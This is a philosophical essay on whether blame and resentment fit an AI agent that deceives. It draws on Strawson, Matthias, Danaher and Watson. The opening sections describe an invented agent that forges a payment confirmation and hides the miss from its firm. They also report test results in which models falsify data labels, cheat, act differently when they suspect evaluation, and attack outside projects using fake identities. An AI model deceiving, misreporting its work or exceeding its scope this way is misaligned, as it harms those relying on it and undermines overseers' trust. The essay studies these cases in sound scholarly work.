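# Blame, resentment and the retribution gap when AI systems deceive

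## What a deceiving AI system does, and what it means to hold someone responsible

When a person's lie causes harm, the liar usually faces the victim's resentment, blame from others and sometimes punishment by a court. AI systems now pay bills, write code and answer customers with little supervision, and some give false accounts of what they have done. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about who, if anyone, should answer for the resulting harm. Part of the dispute concerns what P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes, responses like resentment and gratitude to the good or ill will people show one another. Another part concerns machines that nobody fully controls. Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines would cause harms for which no one could justly be held responsible. John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* later described a mismatch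 between people's wish to punish someone for such harms and the lack of anyone who deserves punishment.

In this invented case, a firm puts an AI agent in charge of paying invoices and uses it as the developer recommends. The agent is a language model that can operate software and send messages on its own. It misses a payment to a supplier. When the supplier asks about the payment, the agent forges a bank confirmation and replies that the money was sent. Its logs contain a plan to conceal the missed payment from both the supplier and the firm. The developer had tested for such conduct with reasonable care before release and found none. The supplier trusts the confirmation, orders materials it then cannot pay for, and loses $40,000.

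### Error, falsehood, deception and scheming

The agent made an error when it missed the payment, and then deceived the supplier with its confirmation. Its records showed that no money had left the account, and it produced the confirmation because the message would lead the supplier to believe otherwise. Deception is conduct that aims to give someone a belief that the deceiver's own information contradicts. If the bank's software had wrongly reported success and the agent had repeated what its records showed, the supplier might have lost the same $40,000, but the agent's statement would have been false without being deceptive. Deception also doesn't require a false sentence. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for strategic deception, also counts cases where a system strategically omits or conceals something that users or developers would consider important.

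The word "aims" can apply to an agent without a mind. It can mean that the agent's output would have been different if its record of the failed payment or its prediction of what the supplier would believe had been different. Whether anything in the agent amounts to a belief or an intention is a separate question, and it matters more for blame than for detecting deception.

An AI system is scheming when it pursues a goal its developers or users did not intend and hides this from them. An agent whose manager tells it to stall creditors with a fake receipt deceives the creditors but hides nothing from its user, so it is not scheming. In its 2026 simulations of misbehaving agents, Anthropic makes a related distinction between a model that follows a harmful request and one that pursues a motivation of its own. The agent in the supplier case lied without being told to and also hid this from the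 firm, so it was scheming, though on a small scale.

AI models deceive in tests at widely varying rates. The nearest match to the supplier case comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests on that model. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. When asked some follow-up questions, Astra repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction, much as the invented agent covers one failure with another. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. Apollo puts little weight on the low rate because, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned in about half of samples that it might be under evaluation, and a model may behave better in such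 cases than it would at work.

AI systems can also deceive outsiders. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the UK government, put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked software projects outside the exercise, including by inventing fake identities to deceive the projects' developers. It behaved this way in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

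AISI has also measured cheating, which it defines as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut to a goal. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports rates for five models over 475 runs each, ranging from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called the conduct wrong less than half the time. Cheating alone is not deception, and the figures do not distinguish a model that hides its cheating from one that does not classify what it did as cheating.

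Evidence of long-running deception is harder to find. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model complies more often than other recent Claude models with system prompts that ask it to assert things it knows to be false, yet the company's monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception. Such findings are only as reliable as the records behind them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* acknowledges that its results depend on researchers being able to read and trust a model's written reasoning, and Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than its predecessor did. The supplier case assumes that the log is accurate, but a real investigator would have to argue that it is.

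### Causing harm, deserving blame and paying for it

Danaher, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the philosopher Nicole Vincent, treats responsibility as a bundle of relations between an agent, its actions and their outcomes. Causal responsibility means that the agent's conduct brought about the outcome. Moral or legal responsibility, which Danaher treats as one category here, means that the agent is also a proper subject of blame. That usually depends on whether it had the right mental capacities and exercised them at the time. Liability is what the agent must bear as a result. Its two forms are compensation, which pays the victim back, and punishment, which makes the wrongdoer suffer harm and public condemnation. A drunk driver who injures a pedestrian is responsible in all these senses. The driver caused the injury, deserves blame for it, pays damages and goes to jail.

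In the supplier case, the senses of responsibility apply differently. Several parties are clearly causally responsible. The agent forged the confirmation, the firm put it in charge of invoices, and the developer built it. The loss required all three.

Moral responsibility is much harder to find. For blame that would justify punishment, Danaher requires that someone intended the harm, or was recklessly indifferent or grossly negligent about it, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. The developer looked for this conduct and did not find it. The firm used the product as recommended. The agent comes closest to having intended anything, but it is unclear whether a log entry that reads like an intention reflects one, or whether the agent understands at all why lying to a supplier is wrong.

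Compensation is the easier half of liability. The firm still owes the original invoice. The further $40,000 is less certain under fault-based rules, which typically make a defendant liable only if it owed the victim a duty of care and fell below the required standard. Many of these tests depend on whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Danaher, drawing on the legal scholar Ryan Calo, thinks learning machines make foreseeability harder to establish because they do things their makers did not expect. For deception, this problem looks smaller in 2026 than it did when Danaher wrote, because a developer who reads the published evaluations knows that agents sometimes misreport their work, even if it cannot predict which invoice will be affected. Where fault-based rules fail, lawmakers can impose strict liability, which makes a party pay without proof of fault, or set up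 a fund that pays victims.

A fund can pay compensation that is owed even when nobody is culpable, but it cannot take punishment in a wrongdoer's place, at least on the retributivist view. Retributivists hold that wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve it and in proportion to their wrong, and a fund cannot deserve punishment.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias starts from the premise that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives based on them. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who runs it within that specification accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, responsibility goes back to the manufacturer.

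A machine that keeps learning after delivery upsets this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the system had changed its own settings while in use. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum in the long run. But the system learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of its normal working, not defects that a better programmer would have removed. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face harms that it cannot assign to anyone under traditional ideas of responsibility.

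In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) considers who might stand trial after an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft does so for reasons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would require too many resources, so the case looks much more like wrongdoing than a fault in a lift does.

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. If they were not, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home, since an autonomous machine is by definition one that may make choices its programmers did not predict. The commanding officer resembles someone who fires long-range artillery and accepts that shells may go astray, but the comparison weakens the more the machine really chooses its own targets. Sparrow holds that nothing can be morally responsible unless it can be punished, and he doubts that a machine could suffer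 in the way punishment requires. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but do not understand enough to answer for what they do. He concludes that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it.

The agent in the supplier case is a commercial product, like the lift, but its conduct looks deliberate, like the aircraft's. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) helps show that a gap opens only if the machine is not a fit subject of responsibility and the person who deployed it neither foresaw nor authorised what it did. Had the firm told its agent to fob off creditors, it would have authorised the deception and there would be no gap. The law has long held people responsible for what they do through an innocent party. For example, a woman who has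 her unsuspecting ten-year-old stir poison into his father's tea is guilty of the poisoning herself.

The size of the gap depends on how much control responsibility requires, and Matthias seems to require too much. He correctly notes that knowing how often lifts run well doesn't rule out a particular failure, and he dismisses statistical knowledge for that reason. But people are often held responsible for taking known risks. A driver who knows the brakes are worn can be responsible for a crash without knowing at which corner they would fail. Similarly, a firm that lets an agent handle payments unchecked, knowing that a small share of agents misreport, has chosen to take a risk and can be held responsible for that choice. The firm is still responsible for something less than forgery. If the risk was worth taking and the precautions were adequate, there may be nothing to blame the firm for,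 even though the supplier was lied to.

### Whether blame is fitting, useful or permissible

"Nobody is to blame" can mean that nobody deserves blame, that blaming anyone would do no good, or that blaming anyone would be wrong. People often switch between these meanings without noticing.

Blame is fitting when its target did wrong and can answer for it, just as fear is fitting when its object is dangerous. If someone mistakes a rope for a snake, their fear is not fitting, and paying them to stay afraid would not make it so. Blame is useful when it has good effects, such as deterring others or getting a fault repaired. It is permissible when the person blaming wrongs no one by doing so, which depends partly on the strength of the evidence, the severity of the response and the blamer's own record.

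If the supplier publicly named the developer's lead tester online as the person who caused the loss, and this frightened other developers into testing more thoroughly, the blame would be useful. But it would not be fitting, because the tester had taken reasonable care, and publicly singling out a blameless employee would hardly be permissible. If a human clerk had instead forged the confirmation and died the next day, resentment of the clerk would be fitting, even though it could no longer change the clerk's behavior. If the clerk were alive, and the supplier had for years sent forged receipts to its own creditors, the clerk would deserve blame, but the supplier would be in a poor position to blame the clerk.

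The supplier might type an angry complaint to the agent itself. This is probably permissible, since as far as anyone knows it harms nobody, and it is useful if the developer reads the complaint and fixes the fault. But a complaint can be permissible and useful whether or not the agent can deserve the anger.

The arguments for a responsibility gap address different questions. Matthias mostly asks what it would be unjust to do to manufacturers and operators. Sparrow adds that grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for a death and why it happened. Danaher distinguishes most explicitly between what people do and what they ought to do. He expects people to keep blaming robots and their makers, and says that in many cases they will be wrong to do so.

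## Strawson on resentment, excuses and exemptions

In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson began with how people react when someone hurts them. He thought philosophers had misunderstood blame because they had lost sight of those reactions. Most arguments for a responsibility gap begin instead with a theory of when someone deserves blame, then look for a person who meets its conditions.

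The dispute at the time was about determinism, roughly the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens, including every human choice. Strawson's "optimists" held that blame and punishment would still make sense if determinism were true, because these practices influence how people behave. His "pessimists" replied that blame is just only when people deserve it, and that nobody can deserve it without a kind of freedom that determinism rules out. The pessimists were right that influence isn't enough. McKenna and Russell, in *Perspectives on P.F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment"*, recall the old objection that children and animals respond to rewards and punishments but are clearly not responsible agents. Strawson agreed that the optimists had left something out, but he looked for it in ordinary human feelings rather than in a special kind of freedom.

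### Resentment and the demand for goodwill

If someone steps on another person's hand by accident while trying to help, it may hurt as much as a deliberate stamp, but it doesn't provoke the same resentment. Gratitude works the same way in Strawson's account. People feel grateful for a benefit that someone meant them to have, but not for one that was a side effect of another plan. Both feelings respond to quality of will, meaning the regard, disregard or malice that a person's conduct expresses. In some cases, such as a deliberate snub, the injury consists almost entirely of the attitude.

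These reactions rest on a demand that other people show some goodwill, or at least no malice or indifference. How much people demand depends on the relationship, so a friend who ignores a message may cause offence where a stranger would not. For Strawson, to make the demand is to be prone to resentment when someone disregards it, not to adopt a rule first and then enforce it by resenting offenders. On this view, a manager who claims to insist on honesty but wouldn't mind if the staff lied is not really insisting on it.

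Hieronymi (2024), in *Strawson's Ethical Naturalism*, gives a formula that covers resentment and related attitudes. A reactive attitude is p's reaction to what p believes about the quality of q's will toward r. In resentment, p and r are the same person, the one wronged. In indignation, all three are different, as when a bystander is angry that a shopkeeper cheated a customer. In guilt, p and q are the same, because wrongdoers react to their own ill will toward someone else. The formula mentions p's belief because p can be wrong about q's will, and an excuse corrects that error. The formula does not quite fit every case. Heyndels, in *Excuses, Exemptions, and the Challenges to Social Naturalism*, a review of Hieronymi's earlier book on Strawson, points out that a mother may be grateful to someone who helped her son, although gratitude is supposed to concern how others treat oneself.

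Strawson thinks these attitudes are connected. Someone who resented every slight but never felt indignation on anyone else's behalf would be a kind of moral solipsist, and he doubts that such a person could exist. He connects punishment to these attitudes too. People who feel resentment or indignation withdraw some goodwill from an offender, including some of their usual wish to spare others suffering, but they still treat the offender as a member of the moral community who has violated its demands. Offenders who feel guilty may accept punishment as their due.

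### Excuses, exemptions and the objective attitude

Suppose a human clerk tells a supplier that a payment has gone out when it hasn't. If the clerk was repeating an incorrect bank report, the clerk has an excuse, because the statement didn't express ill will. Strawson's examples of excuses include "He didn't know", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative". An excuse changes how people see the act, but not how they see the agent. They still demand goodwill from the clerk, and conclude that the clerk never failed to show it.

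An exemption changes how people see the agent. If the clerk had delusions about the firm and its creditors, the supplier might stop expecting ordinary regard from the clerk at all. Some exemptions are brief, as when someone "wasn't himself", had been under great strain or was acting on a hypnotist's suggestion. Strawson cares more about the lasting ones, and his examples are small children, people with severe mental illness and people whose behavior is compulsive. He later adds people with no moral sense, by which he means people who cannot feel guilt, remorse or obligation.

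People tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude toward someone who is exempt. They think about how to manage, treat, train or avoid the person. This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. Someone who takes a wholly objective view of another person can fight or negotiate with them, but cannot quarrel with them and can only pretend to reason with them. Hieronymi extends the contrast to things and events. People feel frustrated by a flat tyre, disappointed when a bag's strap breaks and relieved when an unsteady board holds their weight, but if they resent the tyre, they usually recognize this as a mistake.

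People can also take the objective attitude toward ordinary adults, whether for relief from a difficult relationship, to plan a policy or out of curiosity. Strawson thinks nobody can keep this up for long. Taking this attitude also doesn't exempt anyone in the usual sense, because a person who decides to "manage" an exhausting colleague needn't believe that the colleague has any incapacity.

### Whether the practice needs an outside justification

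Strawson asked whether accepting determinism should make people give up these attitudes entirely. Determinism wouldn't give everyone an excuse for everything. If everyone always had an excuse, nobody would ever act from ill will, and Strawson remarks that this would result from universal goodwill, not from determinism. Determinism couldn't exempt everyone either, because people grant lasting exemptions to those who are too abnormal or immature for ordinary adult relationships, and not everyone can be abnormal.

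Strawson grants that taking the objective attitude toward everybody is conceivable, but he thinks humans couldn't do it, because part of being in a personal relationship is being open to reactions such as resentment and gratitude. He adds that when people take an objective view of someone with severe mental illness, they do so because ordinary relations with that person have become impossible, not because they have concluded that the behavior had causes.

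Strawson rejects the objection that people may be stuck with an unjustified practice. Within the practice, people can ask whether a particular resentment is justified, and they can revise what they resent. But the practice as a whole comes with human society, and it "neither calls for, nor permits" a justification from outside. He compares it to induction, the habit of drawing conclusions about new cases from past ones. Reflection can improve the standards for judging cause and effect, but people did not choose to reason inductively and could not stop. If people could somehow choose whether to keep their reactive attitudes, they would have to weigh what human life would gain or lose, and whether determinism is true would not affect that choice.

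Not everyone accepts the comparison. Heyndels quotes the philosopher Gary Watson, who asks why a sceptic who worries that people have good reason to stop blaming one another should care that they can't. Heyndels thinks Hieronymi reads Strawson correctly here, but that critics won't be convinced without many more examples of meaningless demands for justification. Even if the reply succeeds, it defends only the practice as a whole. It doesn't show that someone is right to resent a particular target, such as a dog, a corporation or a machine, because that question arises within the practice.

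### The conditions Strawson later listed

In 1995 Strawson took part of the argument back. De Mesel (2022), in *Taking the Straight Path*, recovers a little-read exchange with the philosopher Rajendra Prasad. Prasad was willing to grant that determinism gives nobody an excuse or an exemption, but he asked why it couldn't make resentment inappropriate all by itself. If Strawson's excuses and exemptions are only some of the things that make resentment inappropriate, determinism may be another. If they are supposed to be the only ones, the argument assumes what it set out to prove. Strawson accepted this criticism as conclusive. He then did what he had avoided in 1962 and said what it takes to act freely and responsibly:

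- No overwhelming compulsion, external or internal, made the agent do it.
- The agent had the material and mental resources to do otherwise.
- The agent had the opportunity to do otherwise.
- The agent knew what they were doing.
- The agent was aware of other possibilities.
- The agent chose in the light of their beliefs, preferences and attitudes, including moral attitudes.

Strawson found nothing here that determinism would rule out. Saying that someone could have helped normally means that they weren't too weak or too poor to help. Their character may still have led them to refuse. If a friend defends them by saying that helping wasn't in their nature, most people will think worse of the person who refused.

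Resentment isn't on the list. De Mesel argues that Strawson had changed his emphasis and not his theory, because the conditions explain how the concept of responsibility works, while the attitudes help explain why people have it. They have it because they care about the will behind what others do. Ignorance and compulsion matter to responsibility because they affect what an act can show about the agent's will.

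This is a plausible way to fit Strawson's early and late work together, though De Mesel acknowledges a drawback. Strawson had once thought he didn't need to explain how determinism leaves people free to do otherwise, but he came to think that he did. The list of conditions also lets people examine an unfamiliar kind of agent without first asking whether anyone is inclined to resent it, a practical difference that De Mesel doesn't discuss.

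### Whether responsibility depends on attitudes or capacities

Philosophers influenced by Strawson disagree about whether people are responsible because others hold them responsible, or the other way round. On the boldest reading, someone is responsible simply because others resent them or are disposed to. If so, people with severe mental illness would become responsible for what they do as soon as enough others blamed them, which is absurd.

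De Mesel and Heyndels, in *The Facts and Practices of Moral Responsibility*, reject that reading because it leaves no room for mistakes about who is responsible. They defend a weaker claim, which they call a criterion thesis, that a community's practices determine what counts as being responsible, but whether a particular person meets those criteria is a matter of fact. If everyone started calling chairs "tables", no chair would turn into a table, but the word "table" would gradually take on a broader meaning. Likewise, a society that knowingly and systematically blamed people with severe mental illness would have a different concept of responsibility. Its members could correctly call these people "responsible", but they wouldn't mean what we mean by the word now.

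David Shoemaker's account lies between the bold reading and the criterion thesis. It holds that people are responsible when, and because, it would be fitting to react to them with resentment or a similar attitude. The account allows for mistakes, since people often resent someone when it isn't fitting. But De Mesel thinks it has trouble with ordinary explanations. If a woman didn't know she would cause some harm, her ignorance seems to explain why she isn't responsible for it. It is hard to see how it could if the explanation has to start with whether resentment is fitting.

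Other philosophers start from what the target of resentment can do. Building on Watson and R. Jay Wallace, McGeer argues in *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism* that resentment expresses a demand for goodwill, and that it makes sense to address a demand only to an agent who can understand and meet it. A toddler can't, and so is exempt no matter how many people are angry. McGeer also thinks that attitudes like resentment help regulate future behavior, so on her reading Strawson kept part of the optimists' view.

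These readings agree in most human cases, because nearly all the adults whom people resent have the relevant capacities. They disagree when people resent something that lacks those capacities. If resentment alone were enough, angry drivers could make their cars blameworthy, and angry users could do the same to an AI system. On the capacities reading, no one can conclude from their anger that the target is blameworthy without finding out what it can understand and do. The criterion thesis implies the same, with one complication. If the anger became a settled practice, people might keep using the word "responsible" after its meaning had changed, perhaps without noticing.

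Hieronymi argues that a person has enough capacity if they have what is statistically ordinary in their community. Strawson said that people take the objective attitude toward someone whose condition makes them incapable of "ordinary" personal relationships, and Hieronymi takes "ordinary" literally. She therefore thinks a condition that everyone shared could never exempt everyone.

She imagines a society in which everyone naturally has only the memory, attention and self-control that people now have when fairly drunk. They would expect less of one another, rather than constantly exempting one another, and outbursts or broken promises that now seem disrespectful would be unremarkable. Expectations can also vary within a society, and she mentions primary school classrooms, homes for people with failing memories and the mafia. Heyndels reports her view that if human memory and attention improved,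 people would demand more of each other.

An obvious objection is that if disrespect is whatever falls short of ordinary conduct, a society in which nearly everyone is a bigot has nothing to reproach itself with. Hieronymi replies that people can criticize common standards by appealing to ideals such as equality, even though others will dispute those ideals. Such criticism can also change the standards. People will find a reformer unreasonable, and learn to ignore him, if he demands more self-control than human beings are capable of. But they can learn to respect a group they have looked down on, and a community of reformers who keep resenting the old conduct may eventually change what everyone else expects. Hieronymi admits that this is armchair social science. Her reply seems an adequate defence against relativism, but it makes the standard depend on which ideals happen to win acceptance.

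A standard based on ordinary capacities makes exemption depend partly on who else is in the community, so an agent could, oddly, gain or lose an exemption without changing. Hieronymi is writing about humans, who have a will to react to, but Heyndels shows why we can't assume that anything else does. In her book, Hieronymi says that people "excuse" a puppet when they discover that it has no will. Yet she also says that an excuse leaves the demand for goodwill in place, and nobody keeps demanding goodwill from something they know is a puppet. So one has to ask whether an agent has a will before asking whether its capacities are ordinary enough.

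### Why people resent lies differently from mistakes

A traveller asks a stranger the way to the station, goes where she points and misses the train. If she misremembered the turning, he may be annoyed, but she has the excuse that she didn't realize her mistake. If she sent him the wrong way for fun, he will resent her, even though he has missed the same train. If she had no idea where the station was and guessed because she didn't want to admit it, she showed some indifference to whether he got there, though no malice, and a little resentment seems fitting.

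Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), uses requests for directions as an everyday example of trust between strangers. She distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbors used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down or betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits. Trusting people means depending on their goodwill, which involves accepting that they could do harm while not expecting them to. People often trust and rely on someone at the same time. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper's wish for profit to keep the food safe, and also trust the shopkeeper not to want anyone to fall ill.

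Baier's later lectures, *Trust*, describe trust as involving a belief in the other person's goodwill and competence. This helps to explain the difference between a lie and an honest mistake. A mistake shows that the speaker was less competent than the listener believed, at least on that occasion, while a lie usually shows a lack of goodwill. A lie also works only because the listener trusts the speaker, so the victim has in a sense helped the liar. That may be why people who have been deceived often feel foolish as well as angry.

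Baier's definition is too broad, because a swindler may depend on a victim's kindness without trusting the victim. Richard Holton's 1994 account handles this case better. As *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* summarizes it, trust is reliance from a participant stance, which is Strawson's term for treating others as people one can resent or thank. The swindler relies on the victim's kindness the way a burglar relies on a loose window. The same article raises a problem for both Baier and Holton. People rely on things for practical reasons, but trust doesn't seem to respond to such reasons. A climber with only one rope has an excellent reason to rely on it, but having only one possible babysitter doesn't make her trustworthy. So trust may not be a kind of reliance. The difference between betrayal and disappointment doesn't depend on whether it is.

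Strawson says that a person who takes a wholly objective attitude toward someone can only pretend to reason with them. He doesn't make the comparison himself, but liars do much the same. They appear to give the listener a reason to believe something, while choosing whatever words will produce the belief. A lie can therefore be insulting even if it does the listener no harm.

Still, not every lie expresses ill will. Someone who lies to a gunman about where his intended victim is hiding can say "It was the only way", which is on Strawson's list of excuses. Mistakes, meanwhile, can show some disregard for others, as when an accountant gives a client the wrong figure because checking seemed like too much trouble. People resent the will behind a false statement, and a lie is strong but imperfect evidence of ill will.

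### A fuel gauge, a con artist and a child

A driver relies on a fuel gauge that falsely shows half a tank, and runs out of fuel on a country road. As with Hieronymi's flat tyre, frustration with the gauge is fitting but resentment isn't. The gauge doesn't need an excuse, because nobody was demanding goodwill from it. If the driver then learns that the seller had tampered with the gauge to hide a leak, it is fitting to resent the seller, and the driver may well feel betrayed. All the accounts above imply that resentment towards the gauge is out of place, but the boldest implies this only as long as drivers don't habitually resent their gauges.

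A con artist poses as a roofer, collects deposits from pensioners on one street and disappears. He meets all six of Strawson's later conditions, and he understands the demand for goodwill very well, because he makes his living by seeming to meet it. The pensioners' sense of betrayal is fitting even if they knew him for only an afternoon, because Baier's kind of trust extends to strangers. Their neighbors can be indignant on their behalf. A detective may find it more useful to view him objectively and work out which street he will try next, but this doesn't exempt the con artist from anything.

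The case is harder if the con artist has never felt guilt and can't. Strawson counts people who lack a moral sense among the exempt, which would mean that a swindler incapable of guilt escapes the resentment that an ordinary swindler deserves. The victims would find this hard to accept, and it isn't clear that they should accept it. One could answer that the con artist only has to understand what others demand of him, and he does. But McGeer's condition also requires that he be able to live up to those demands, and philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether someone who feels no guilt can do that or only imitate it. Hieronymi's test doesn't settle the matter either, because the con artist manages ordinary relationships perfectly well for as long as he profits from them.

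A four-year-old with chocolate on her face says the dog ate the cake. She wants her father to believe it, so this is a lie and not a mistake, and she probably knew she could have told the truth. Most people would still think something was wrong with a father who resented her for it, because she doesn't yet understand what a lie does to someone who trusts her. This suggests that intending to deceive isn't enough to make resentment appropriate. Other four-year-olds may hold the lie against her, though, and on Hieronymi's view a classroom can have its own standards.

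Strawson says that parents can't take either attitude toward a young child in its pure form. They gradually shift from managing the child to treating her as someone who can answer for what she does, and punishing her is both like and unlike punishing an adult. Her father might act more hurt than he is, partly to teach her why the lie matters. Strawson calls such responses rehearsals and says they gradually become genuine. By the time she is twelve, a similar lie may deserve some real resentment, though nobody could say exactly when that became true.

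## Whether resentment fits an AI system that has lied

The AI agent that forged a bank confirmation planned its lie much as a con artist would. But it may understand no better than a four-year-old how a lie affects the person who believes it, and it may have no more inner life than a fuel gauge. Philosophers disagree about which of these similarities should determine whether the deceived supplier's resentment is fitting.

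### The argument that AI systems are exempt

Smith and Vickers (2021), in *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, apply Strawson's account to machines, using Hieronymi's idea that ordinary human capacities set the standard for exemption. Their argument has four steps:

1. Resentment fits only a being that can have reactive attitudes, see other people's reactive attitudes as demands for a certain kind of regard, and respond to those demands.
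2. Reactive attitudes consist partly of emotions, so a being with no inner life can't have them.
3. "Weak AI" may behave just as a person would, but it has no inner life and no will.
4. Weak AI is therefore exempt, and it is a mistake to resent it, however much harm it does.

Weak AI has been compared to a coffee table that someone has banged a knee on. Like Hieronymi's flat tyre, the table can be frustrating, but it has no will for anyone to resent. A weak AI has no such will either, even when it answers an angry user with a convincing apology.

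Smith and Vickers use "strong AI" for a system that behaves like a normal agent and also has an inner life. Resentment could fit such a system if it had the emotional capacities that are ordinary among humans, since Smith and Vickers don't think being made of code matters morally. Intelligence alone wouldn't be enough. In Dan Brown's novel *Origin*, an AI assistant called Winston arranges its owner's public assassination because this is the most efficient way to publicize his announcement. Winston plans well but has no empathy, so Smith and Vickers don't count it as strong AI.

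They also require that people be disposed to react to the system with resentment and similar attitudes. *Could a robot flirt?* goes further by proposing that machines count as autonomous when members of the moral community respond to the machines' actions with reactive attitudes. Smith and Vickers, like De Mesel and Heyndels, deny that reactions alone can make something responsible.

Much of their argument follows from its definitions. If weak AI has no will, its conduct can't express ill will. It is harder to decide whether a particular system is weak, and the two categories leave out some possible systems. A system might pursue goals, keep track of what people object to and plan around those objections, all without feeling anything. The supplier's agent could be such a system.

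Smith and Vickers admit that nobody can look inside a machine to check for a will, but point out that the same is true of other people. They still want a stricter test for machines, which they borrow from researchers who study octopuses and who, they say, credit an octopus with a human-like capacity only when nothing else explains its behavior. This test is even harder for a language model to pass, because the model has learned from an enormous amount of writing in which people resent, apologize and promise to do better. Imitation could therefore explain almost anything it says about its feelings. The test keeps people from reading remorse into an apology, but a model's failure to pass it is weak evidence that the model feels nothing.

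They also consider whether weak AI could become so common that its capacities would count as ordinary. They answer that even if 55% of the world's population were three or younger, it would be wrong to blame a three-year-old for murder. This seems right, but it means that adult humans remain the reference group even when they are a minority.

### Psychopaths and Robert Harris

If resentment fits only those who can have reactive attitudes themselves, it doesn't fit some humans either. Smith and Vickers accept this, citing psychopaths, who can follow social rules and pass for ordinary members of the community but lack empathy. People may be angry at a psychopath and will probably punish him, but on this view they take an objective attitude once they recognize that he is a psychopath. The psychopath in this debate is a simplified figure, a generally rational person who can't see other people's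 pain as a reason not to hurt them. Real people with the diagnosis may be different.

Philosophers who exempt psychopaths from blame don't agree on the reason. Baxter's *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath* lists several proposals, including that psychopaths lack moral understanding and that they are incapable of full reactive attitudes. The reason matters for AI because a language model can explain why fraud is wrong better than many people can, yet may feel nothing about it. If psychopaths are exempt because they lack certain feelings, the model probably is too, but its case is less clear if they are exempt because they don't understand morality. It is also odd to exempt someone just for being unmoved by a moral reason they understand, since that sounds like an ordinary description of a bad person.

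Gary Watson tested Strawson's account on a real murderer in his 1987 essay *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil*. In 1978 Robert Harris took a car from two teenage boys in San Diego to use in a bank robbery, shot both of them, and later ate the rest of their hamburgers. He is an obvious target for resentment. Watson then describes Harris's childhood, in which his father beat him and his mother rejected him. Readers tend to feel some sympathy for him as a child, but they are still just as horrified by the man he became. His childhood doesn't excuse him in Strawson's sense, because he knew what he was doing and nobody forced him.

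Watson suggests that resentment is a kind of moral address, a demand that its target must be able to understand. McGeer draws on this idea to exempt toddlers, but it is harder to apply to people like Harris. Someone who recognizes no moral claims may be as unable to understand the demand as a toddler is, and so, as Robert H. Wallace describes Watson's worry, extreme evil would exempt a person from responsibility. One reply is to distinguish people who can't understand the demand from people who understand it and refuse to meet it. Harris may have refused, and the refusal is itself something to resent. But this reply doesn't justify resenting a machine that was never able to understand the demand, since it can't have refused.

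Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, describes and disputes Watson's later view of psychopaths. Watson holds that psychopaths can reflect on what they do and stand behind it, so they can accurately be called cruel and not merely dangerous. But holding people accountable means making moral demands of them, and psychopaths lack the capacity for mutual recognition that would make such demands intelligible. On this view, resentment therefore doesn't fit them. The forum post *AI and the second person standpoint* applies the philosopher Stephen Darwall's similar view to machines and concludes that resentment directed at an AI system is incoherent or at best metaphorical.

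Talbert thinks ill will is enough to make resentment fitting, even without moral understanding. A psychopath may be unable to form the thought that his victim's moral standing doesn't matter, but he can judge that her pain is no reason to stop. Her pain matters greatly to her, so his judgment is morally significant to her even if he has no moral concepts. Talbert imagines two people who knowingly injure someone to get what they want, neither of whom thinks about whether this is justified. One could have recognized that it was wrong, and the other, a psychopath, could not. They know the same things about the injury and act for the same reasons. Talbert doesn't think the first person's unused ability to recognize the wrong can make resentment fit one and not the other.

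This view needs a lower limit, or resentment would fit every predator. Watson's imaginary creature Psychlops illustrates where that limit might be. Psychlops can judge that something tastes good and that this is a reason to eat it, but all its other judgments about what to do derive from these. If it eats a person, it treats that person's death as irrelevant, yet it is too simple to be malicious. Talbert agrees that psychopaths are very different from Psychlops. They weigh many kinds of reasons, live among colleagues and relatives, and can oppose someone's interests precisely because those interests are that person's.

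Dana Nelkin doubts that this added sophistication makes a difference. Someone who can't see other people's interests as reasons will fail to respect those people, but Nelkin thinks this isn't the same as holding them in contempt. She describes a psychopath who enjoys watching people have a good time and so makes them happy. He isn't kind, she argues, because he does nothing for their sake, and by the same reasoning a harmful psychopath isn't cruel. Talbert replies that something like gratitude might still fit the psychopath who makes people happy. When a stranger does people a favor and says it was a pleasure, believing him doesn't make them less thankful. Talbert also objects that Nelkin's reasoning implies that blameworthiness requires actual moral understanding and not just the capacity for it, which could excuse many ordinary wrongdoers.

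Nelkin's comparison is a good test of one's reaction to an AI system. If the supplier resents the agent for the forged confirmation, should the supplier also feel grateful for the earlier invoices the agent paid on time? If gratitude seems silly and resentment doesn't, the resentment may be a response to the $40,000 loss and not to any will behind it.

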